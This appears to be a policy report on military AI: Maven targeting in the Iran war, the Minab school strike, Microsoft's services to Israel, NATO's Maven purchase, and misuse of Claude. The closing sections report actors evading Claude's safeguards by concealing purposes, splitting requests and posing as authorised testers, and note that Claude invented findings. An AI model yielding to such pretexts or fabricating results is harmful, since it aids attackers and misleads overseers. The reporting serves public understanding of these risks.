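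The last figure, 5,000 targets in a day, comes from Manson's book by way of Kane and Chaudhry. Manson is a journalist with no stake in the programme, but many of the people she interviewed built it. If American forces had struck 5,000 targets in one day, that day would account for more than a third of the campaign's total. The figure is also five times the first-day figure, which matches the fivefold increase that the anonymous official claimed for language models. It is therefore probably an estimate of how many targets the system could process in a day, not a count of strikes.

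| Figure | Source | What it counts | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Washington Post, March 2026 | Targets struck, or targets proposed | 1,000 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Stanley's sworn statement, June 2026 | Targets attacked | 500 |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley's speech, May 2026 | Targets, or strikes | about 340 |
| 5,000 in a day | Manson's *Project Maven* | Probably processing capacity | 5,000 |

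If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days of the war, about half of the 2,000 targets were hit on the first day and an average of about 330 a day over the next three. The average for the remaining 34 days would then be a little over 320, which would make the first day exceptional and the pace afterwards steady. On the first day of a planned war, forces work through a list of targets that staff prepared in advance, so the total depends on how many targets were ready and how many missiles and aircraft were in range. That total is a poor guide to how quickly Maven finds new targets once fighting has started.

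### What the figures leave out

All four figures measure tempo, and none comes with an error rate. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* breaks down less than 40 percent of the 13,000, listing more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial-base targets. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, while The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

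There is little outside evidence on accuracy, and most of it concerns image recognition. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, an Argentine translation of an American press report, says that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. It attributes the comparison to unnamed specialists and does not say when they made it, so newer image models may do better. If the figures are roughly right, the analyst who checks the yellow boxes has to spend time rejecting a large share of them.

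The American military tested early versions of Maven in Somalia, which allows a longer-term comparison. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the software had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, contrary to its advocates' claims. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis as *Maven's dawn* (2026). A rise in deaths after the software arrived does not show that the software caused it, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change in the same period. The finding still weakens officials' claim that AI has already made bombing safer, because it is up to them to show an improvement.

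Finding targets faster also depletes munitions faster, unless someone decides which targets are worth a missile. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that, according to Stanley, the war revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

### Whether the bombing succeeded

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, published in Noema magazine in August, the defence analyst John Arquilla argues that AI-aided air power failed in this war. He draws on the history of strategic bombing, which attacks an enemy's homeland to make it give in. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, but the Korean War ended in a draw. The United States dropped more bombs by weight on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and still lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of bombing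 and fell only when American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. Arquilla accepts that the 1999 bombing of Serbia contributed to its withdrawal from Kosovo, although it did little damage to the concealed Serbian forces there. He argues that AI speeds up such campaigns without changing the reasons they usually fail, and that the attacks on Iran did not cow its government.

Arquilla had made a shorter version of the case in April, in *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026), while the outcome was still open. Others reached similar conclusions. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that is critical of the war, calls the failure to extract Iran's unconditional surrender one of the most predictable outcomes in military history. Defense One reports that Joshi sees "operational excellence" but no causal mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the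 war. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports a similar judgement in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, but his source is an overheard remark by an unnamed diplomat, which is very weak evidence.

The best reply comes from an essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, which argues that the campaign combined air strikes with naval fire, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame air power alone. This weakens Arquilla's argument, and it weakens the Stimson Center's even more, because the centre says that the United States fought with air power alone. It is equally a problem for enthusiasts for AI targeting. On a Council on Foreign Relations panel, one speaker said the 13,000 strikes had shown other militaries how useful the systems are. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said on the same panel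 that Iran had decided from the start not to contest the conventional fight. Whatever software it uses, an air force that meets little resistance can keep up a pace that would be impossible against a stronger opponent.

Arquilla's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. If strategic bombing usually fails with or without AI, its failure in Iran is weak evidence of how well the AI worked. The campaign's failure does show that striking hundreds of targets a day was not enough to produce the political result Washington wanted. An army with a more limited aim, such as stopping an invasion fleet, might gain much more from the same speed. Arquilla thinks AI is valuable in tactical fighting and points to Ukraine, where drones can complete an attack on their own after Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. He also praises the use of AI in maintenance and supply.

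### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, has received far closer scrutiny than the other 13,000 strikes. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the first morning of the war, while classes were under way.

Reports of the death toll range from about 150 to 175. On 6 March, UN experts cited reports of at least 165 dead schoolgirls (statement published by YubaNet, 2026). Later that month, Air Force Times gave at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, and both Defense One and Breaking Defense used 175. Later counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children. The early numbers probably came from officials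 and rescuers before anyone had matched the dead to a list of names, and the UN experts' statement seems to have described all the victims as pupils. The mission's count is the best available because it is recent and comes from investigators who work for neither government.

The school building had once been part of the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website. American databases nevertheless continued to list the site as military.

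*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that an analyst spotted changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, also describes the analyst's note, which the people who assembled the strike list never saw.

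The Pentagon's investigation has moved slowly. Its preliminary findings, which reached the press by 11 March, pointed to an American missile and outdated intelligence. Trump had blamed Iran that month. A general from outside CENTCOM took over the inquiry. Lawmakers quoted in a CNN report on KEYT said that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that CENTCOM then held it back. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In early July the Associated Press, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found no final accounting after more than 120 days. The report remained unpublished in late October.

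The UN mission published first, saying on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. It found that American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the mission also said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts don't mention this intelligence, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead described an old database entry. Both explanations may be right, since a tip about a commander would seem more credible if the database already listed the building as military.

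### What is known of AI's part in the strike

In March, American officials initially told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common and sometimes devastating human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said the same. According to the article, reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless somebody compared current satellite photographs with older ones. The military has specialists who make such comparisons, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

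The Bloomberg investigation, published in September, complicated this account. Officials involved in the unreleased review said that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on the software. They expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

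All of these accounts rest on unnamed officials, some of whom may have preferred to blame the software and others the staff, but the accounts are compatible. The false record was a human failure, and so was the assumption that a program would catch it. Such mistakes also happened before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building. At Minab, Maven probably carried an old error forward so quickly that few people had a chance to notice it, since work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes.

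Staff cuts had removed a check that did not depend on software. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

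It is unknown whether Claude had any part in recommending the site. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played. This is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude on classified networks. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call with AI's help, though he did not claim knowledge of the inquiry.

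Amodei's answer shows how little a military may have to do to meet a requirement that a human make the decision. If he is right, a person approved the strike, the military complied with the contract, and the missiles still hit a school. The requirement would have made a difference only if the person approving the strike had the time and information to question the recommendation.

### Relying on the machine

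Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to question it. Kane and Chaudhry describe it as well documented and expect language models to make it worse, because the models' recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates and a ranking. Experts cited by The Decoder warn of "cognitive off-loading", in which decision-makers feel detached from the consequences. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as such tools become routine, armed forces may trade human consideration for speed.

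If Bloomberg's sources are right, the error at Minab was that the staff trusted Maven to check the quality of the data, which it did not do. The software's maker regarded data quality as the government's responsibility. Stanley told the conference in May that he wanted "the best human-machine team possible", with each catching the other's mistakes. That works only if it is clear what each is checking.

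Torpey recounts a second incident, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. Because the claim came from a language model, this incident is clearer evidence than Minab of the danger particular to such models, which can produce fluent claims that no original report supports.

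Members of Congress discussed the speed of AI targeting on 16 September. Witnesses told them that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each gets just under three minutes of consideration. This assumes that a single team considers the targets one after another, but many teams work at once and prepare part of the list before a war starts. The real time for each target may have been much longer, or close to nothing for a site that nobody singled out for review.

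In response, CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Such a check might well have saved the school if it could have read the analyst's 2019 note or compared recent images with old ones. But reviewers might look less carefully themselves once they know the software has searched for errors.

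The Pentagon could measure whether the new checks help on balance, for instance by planting false records in an exercise and counting how many get through. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that it has the capacity for such tests. A strategy from January requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, so the model that officers have learned to question may soon be replaced by one with different faults. On 1 May the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. A presidential memorandum in June called for models to be reliable and controllable, but it assigned no office or money to ensure this.

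## Sales of American AI to the Israeli military and NATO

American companies also supply AI to foreign forces. The Israeli military rented language models and storage from Microsoft during the war in Gaza, and in 2025 NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Both buyers are close partners of the United States, and the US government did not stop either deal. Microsoft kept much more control than Palantir did, because Israel used services that ran in Microsoft's data centres, while NATO runs software that Palantir says it cannot switch off.

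### What Israel bought from Microsoft

In January 2025, reporters published details from leaked Israeli defence ministry records and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI models over the internet.

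The Associated Press (AP) followed in February with an investigation based on internal company data and interviews with six current and former members of the Israeli army and more than a dozen technology employees. The Irish Examiner published a long version as *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*. A three-year contract with Microsoft that began in 2021 was worth $133 million and made Israel the company's second-largest military customer after the United States. The Israeli military held at least 635 subscriptions, listed under units, bases or project code words.

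Israel's military also bought OpenAI's models through Azure, so OpenAI could say it had no partnership with the military. OpenAI's terms barred military use until about a year before the investigation, when the company began to allow "national security use cases that align with our mission."

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) gives the best-known figure for growth in the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology, a rise of nearly 200 times from just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to the peak in March 2024. DCD, a trade publication on data centres, reports a much smaller rise from the leaked documents, to 64 times the September 2023 level. The two figures use different baselines and may count different services. Both compare use with a period when the military used these tools little, so they show how fast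 use grew but not how much AI the military used.

The amount of data the military stored on Microsoft servers grew far less, doubling to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. By the AP's reckoning, that is enough to hold the Library of Congress's whole book collection about 350 times over. Text takes up little space, so much of this was probably audio, images or video.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He used it to search long texts, for example for people giving each other directions, and could then check the results against the military's own systems to locate those people. TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025) reports that translation tools and OpenAI's models on Azure made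 up nearly 75 percent of the military's use, presumably of AI services. The company data do not show which OpenAI models the military used.

### Israel's own targeting systems

The programs that propose people and buildings for attack are Israeli. Gospel, which the military launched in early 2021, sorts through intelligence to suggest targets for strikes. Lavender uses machine learning to score people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An officer who used these systems said the score draws on family ties and intercepted calls, among other intelligence. Both systems were separate from the commercial models on Azure.

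The two kinds of system are connected because a translated call can become evidence for a target. One officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though the AP does not say whose software produced the translations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can output words that nobody spoke. The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target.

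Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the AP's findings the first confirmation that armies were using commercial AI models directly in warfare. The evidence supports her claim if warfare includes the intelligence work that precedes a strike, but it does not show an OpenAI model choosing a target.

A particular death can rarely be traced to one of these tools. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint every target for three years. In this case it had probably identified a house, and people in the target room had then decided to strike the car. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

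The Israeli military defends its use of AI by saying that it produces targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the AP that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve a single air strike, and that the military now approved hundreds a week. He worried that some reviewers would be afraid to contradict the AI in case they were wrong.

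Israel has also built its own language model. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an elite military intelligence cyber unit, was training the model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, the Guardian's account in the Irish Examiner, reported that a former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the project had partly revealed it in a public talk. Experts warned that such a model could worsen biases and make mistakes.

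Unit 8200 would still have had this model if companies had refused to sell it commercial ones. No company could have sold the unit an equivalent, because the training data came from its own surveillance. Few armies have both the intercepts and the engineers to build a similar model.

### Microsoft's 2025 cut-off

Microsoft at first defended its business with Israel. In May 2025 it confirmed that it had provided AI to the Israeli military for the war but denied that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, The Boston Globe). The company said it had found no evidence that the military had broken its terms, which forbid using its products to inflict harm in any way the law prohibits. But it also conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what they did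 through other cloud providers, so the lack of evidence was weak support for its denial (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store vast numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

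Microsoft based this decision on financial statements, emails and other business records, because it does not open customers' content in such reviews. The records contained evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources with information that Microsoft could not access, so even a provider that runs the servers may need a leak to discover that a customer has broken its terms.

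Unit 8200 probably lost little of its archive when Microsoft cut off its service within seven weeks of the August report. The Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

The decision also covered only some of the ministry's subscriptions, and Smith said it did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. A supplier's ability to enforce a wider ban does not settle whether the buyer's conduct justifies one.

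### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought a complete platform, Palantir's Maven, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO's procurement agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after the alliance set out what it needed, according to the NATO Communications and Information Agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids, and a representative of NATO's military headquarters told Janes that nine member countries already used Maven.

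Staff officers can use Maven to check a friendly unit's supplies, look up targeting data on a potential enemy or find social-media reports of local unrest (Breaking Defense, 2025). NATO says Maven also supports planning and targeting. By July 2026 NATO was using it to track Russian forces, according to a Times report summarised by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

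NATO's purchase announcement mentioned language models without naming any. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* says that Maven supports any AI model and gives those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples. This suggests that NATO can replace one supplier's model without replacing Maven, which the Pentagon could not easily do with Claude in February 2026. The examples do not show which models officers use for which tasks, or that any language model helps to select targets.

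The Maven Smart System received full security accreditation for classified networks in June 2026, according to Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that all 32 member countries had access, but Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the programme, complained that many officers of his rank preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

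Each NATO member controls access to its own secrets. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that running a language model over large collections of data could compromise that control unless NATO builds in safeguards. For instance, a model's summary might show an officer information from another country's file that the officer isn't allowed to open.

### Whether the seller can switch it off

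European governments worry instead that Washington could disable the software. That worry grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that restrictions on its Starshield satellite service had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms such as interceptor drones. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the service, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected political pressure, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries. The dispute was about satellite links, not a language model, but it showed European buyers the risk of depending on an American supplier.

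Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, responded that neither the company nor the US government could remotely switch off Maven. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that he also said customers could operate the software without Palantir's employees. Mosley was speaking for the seller, but the claim is technically plausible for software on a customer's own servers. It does not cover updates, repairs or new models, which a supplier could withhold.

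Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command said in April that it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley answered that any Palantir staff involved would be cleared citizens of the country concerned. The French Army has developed its own language model, Berthier, for staff officers (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

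In November 2026, Poland signed a five-year, $300 million contract for Palantir's Maven platform. *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data, encryption keys and servers will stay under Polish control. The announcement described combining data from drones, satellites and radars, so the contract is evidence of growing demand for the platform rather than for a particular language model.

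The terms that reassure Poland also require Washington to decide before delivery whether to trust the buyer. Washington can still delay that decision for the newest models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes allies' frustration that Washington decides which of them may use the most capable models for cyber operations.

### Which licences the suppliers needed

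Neither the AP investigation nor Microsoft's September statement mentions an export licence, and Microsoft probably did not need one, since BIS has not treated remote access as an export. If Microsoft placed OpenAI's weights in a data centre in Israel or the Netherlands, that would have been an export, but no control-list entry covered weights for most of the period. BIS added an entry in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it. The American military end-use rule also does not cover Israel.

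It is less certain whether ITAR covered Microsoft's technical help. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft's staff worked within Israeli units to support their use of its services. Ordinary cloud support is probably not a "defense service" under ITAR, because Azure is not a weapon. But an American engineer who helped connect Azure to a controlled targeting system might have needed the State Department's approval. The published accounts do not describe the work in enough detail to tell whether approval was needed.

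Maven is harder to classify than Azure because Palantir developed it for military use. The US Munitions List includes some command-and-control systems specially designed to work with listed weapons. If NATO's version meets that description, Palantir needed the State Department's approval to supply it. Otherwise, the EAR applies, and exports to most NATO members would face few obstacles. NATO did not mention a licence in its announcement, but there may have been one. Whether or not there was a licence, the United States was one of the allies that agreed to the purchase.

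The language models inside Maven may not need a licence even if the platform does. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and the EAR does not cover published software. Mistral is French, so American law would apply to its models only in unusual circumstances.

### How an arms sale compares

A company that wants to sell missiles to Israel or Poland needs the State Department's permission, unless the Pentagon sells them to the foreign government itself. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the buyer may use the weapons only for approved purposes such as self-defence, and may not pass them on without the US government's consent. US officials can inspect how the buyer stores and uses them.

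The act also requires the government to notify Congress of large sales. In 2021 the thresholds for Israel and NATO members were $25 million for major equipment and $100 million for other defence articles and services. Microsoft's $133 million contract would have exceeded the $100 million threshold if the law had counted cloud services as defence services. Congress has 15 days to consider a sale to Israel or a NATO member, and 30 days for most other buyers. It can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

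Human-rights review is less strict than these procedures suggest. Under presidential policy, officials must consider the risk of abuses but can decide how much weight to give it. The Leahy laws are stricter. They bar American assistance to a foreign military unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, but they do not cover purchases made with a buyer's own money. Like these laws, Microsoft's cut-off applied to a single unit, but the company chose the standard, investigated the case and imposed the penalty itself.

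An arms-sale procedure might not have changed the outcome in Israel. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. In December 2023 the State Department twice declared an emergency to send Israel ammunition without waiting for congressional review. The same government would probably have approved translation software too. A licensing officer in 2021 also could not easily have foreseen what Unit 8200 would later store in the Netherlands.

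The larger difference is that notice to Congress usually makes a large arms sale public before delivery, so opponents can object while the government can still refuse it. The public learned the details of Microsoft's 2021 contract from leaked documents more than three years after it began. By then, the military had already made its heaviest recorded use of the services.

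## Use of American models by rival forces

The US government could have stopped the sales to Israel and NATO before delivery, but users in Iran, Russia and China have obtained American models without permission. Some hid their location to open accounts with Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in those countries, and others downloaded weights that an American company had published. How much this matters for export policy depends on what these users could have done without the models.

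Most of what the public knows about the accounts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic can investigate customers of its commercial service in ways it cannot investigate users on the Pentagon's classified networks. But it picked the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such use is. The company also benefits if readers think its models are powerful and its investigators effective. Its statements about "uplift", meaning what AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of a user's work, are judgements by its own staff, who did not compare similar groups working with and without Claude.

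### Handbooks on the US Navy

One user, whom Anthropic links to Iran, asked Claude to collect and analyse public data on American naval forces in the region and develop targeting recommendations from it. Claude helped build a program that compiled the data into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The material included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast by transponder, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of public websites that expose naval movements. It also included a roster of American personnel, which the user had taken from the captions of public military photographs.

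The user then had Claude catalogue known security flaws in satellite terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial controls of the kinds found on ships. The same account was also used to develop software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a mass-surveillance platform that combines number-plate recognition with interception of mobile-phone identifiers. That makes a connection to the Iranian state likely, although Anthropic does not name an agency.

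Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar activity, and passed what it knew to government authorities. The company does not explain how it found the user or how long the work had gone on, and it reports no attack that relied on the handbooks. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) describes the user as trying to target naval forces. The experts quoted in its headline say AI makes targeting easier, which is a fair description of what Claude provided. The shipping news site gCaptain called the product "targeting data" in the headline of Schuler (2026), *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, a phrase that can mean anything from a description of a ship to coordinates for a missile.

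The handbooks were probably closer to the first. A destroyer moving at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so a missile crew needs a position that is no more than a few minutes old. Commercial satellite images usually take longer than that to arrive, and a warship can switch off its transponder. The handbooks would be more useful for slower work, such as learning to recognise particular ships or choosing sailors to deceive with false messages.

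All the ingredients were public, so a few analysts who could program could have assembled the same handbooks without Claude. The model saved labour and may have allowed one person to do the work of several. Iran could also get some material of this kind without an account anywhere. The Chinese company MizarVision used AI to label near real-time satellite images of American forces across the Middle East and published the results, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The publication was reportedly followed by attacks on bases in the images. This does not prove that the attackers used the images, but a picture of a base stays useful for much longer than a picture of a ship because bases do not move.

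Iran's military use of AI is also much broader than one Claude account. A July analysis by Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks security threats, has separate sections on AI in Iran's drones, missiles and naval operations.

### Help with building weapons

In other cases Claude did engineering work that is harder to replace than a search of public websites. A cell in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for a rocket whose flight computer was an ordinary phone-class processor. According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

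The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the users' requests, but the users hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single conversation revealed it. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

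A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Each drone would carry its own small language model, so the finished weapon would work without a connection to Anthropic. The team said it had received money from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this and does not think the team was a state body.

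The makers used Claude to develop these weapons, but it was not part of the weapons themselves, so banning the makers did not disable the code they already had. Claude probably helped more here than in the naval case, because good guidance engineers are scarcer than people who can search photo captions. But both groups already had hardware and some expertise, and the only field test Anthropic describes went badly.

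Claude also helped a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau get around existing export controls. The manager used it to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and to draft enquiries that concealed the final customer. Briefings that Claude helped write for the manager's director openly described the purpose as evading European trade controls. Smugglers did this kind of paperwork long before AI. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because the individual requests looked ordinary.

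### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign in which Claude carried out much of the work itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

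Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that human operators chose the targets and built a framework that gave Claude one technical task at a time. Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators pretended to be a security firm testing systems with the owners' permission. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

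Security specialists quickly questioned this account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others, including the researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses that let other defenders check whether the same group has attacked them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the people behind such warnings of trying to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. He also had an interest in the matter, because Meta published open models.

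The figure of 80 to 90 percent is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not explain whether it counted commands, hours or stages of an attack. Ordinary scanning programs already perform thousands of operations without a person, and the group relied mostly on widely available tools of this kind. A high share of automated work therefore does not by itself show that the model made the group more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, such as passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check the results.

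Later evidence has made the central claim more credible. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all of it in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. Both models are newer than the one the Chinese group used, so the test does not settle what happened in 2025, but it does show that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

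Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for several of the cyber cases in its 2026 report. In one of these cases, a Russian group attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or drone industry. The group took control of systems that run hotel wi-fi and used them to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which independently supports the account of the intrusions, though not of Claude's part in them.

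According to Anthropic, that group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until it evaded them. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise malware, because the attacker then has to pay skilled people to make more. The agents greatly reduce that cost.

Anthropic concedes that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious ones. Claude mainly saved labour. In the Chinese city of Changsha, a group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the group's automated processes found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group had some experience, since one of the students had interned at a security company, but it would normally have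 needed many more skilled people to work at that rate.

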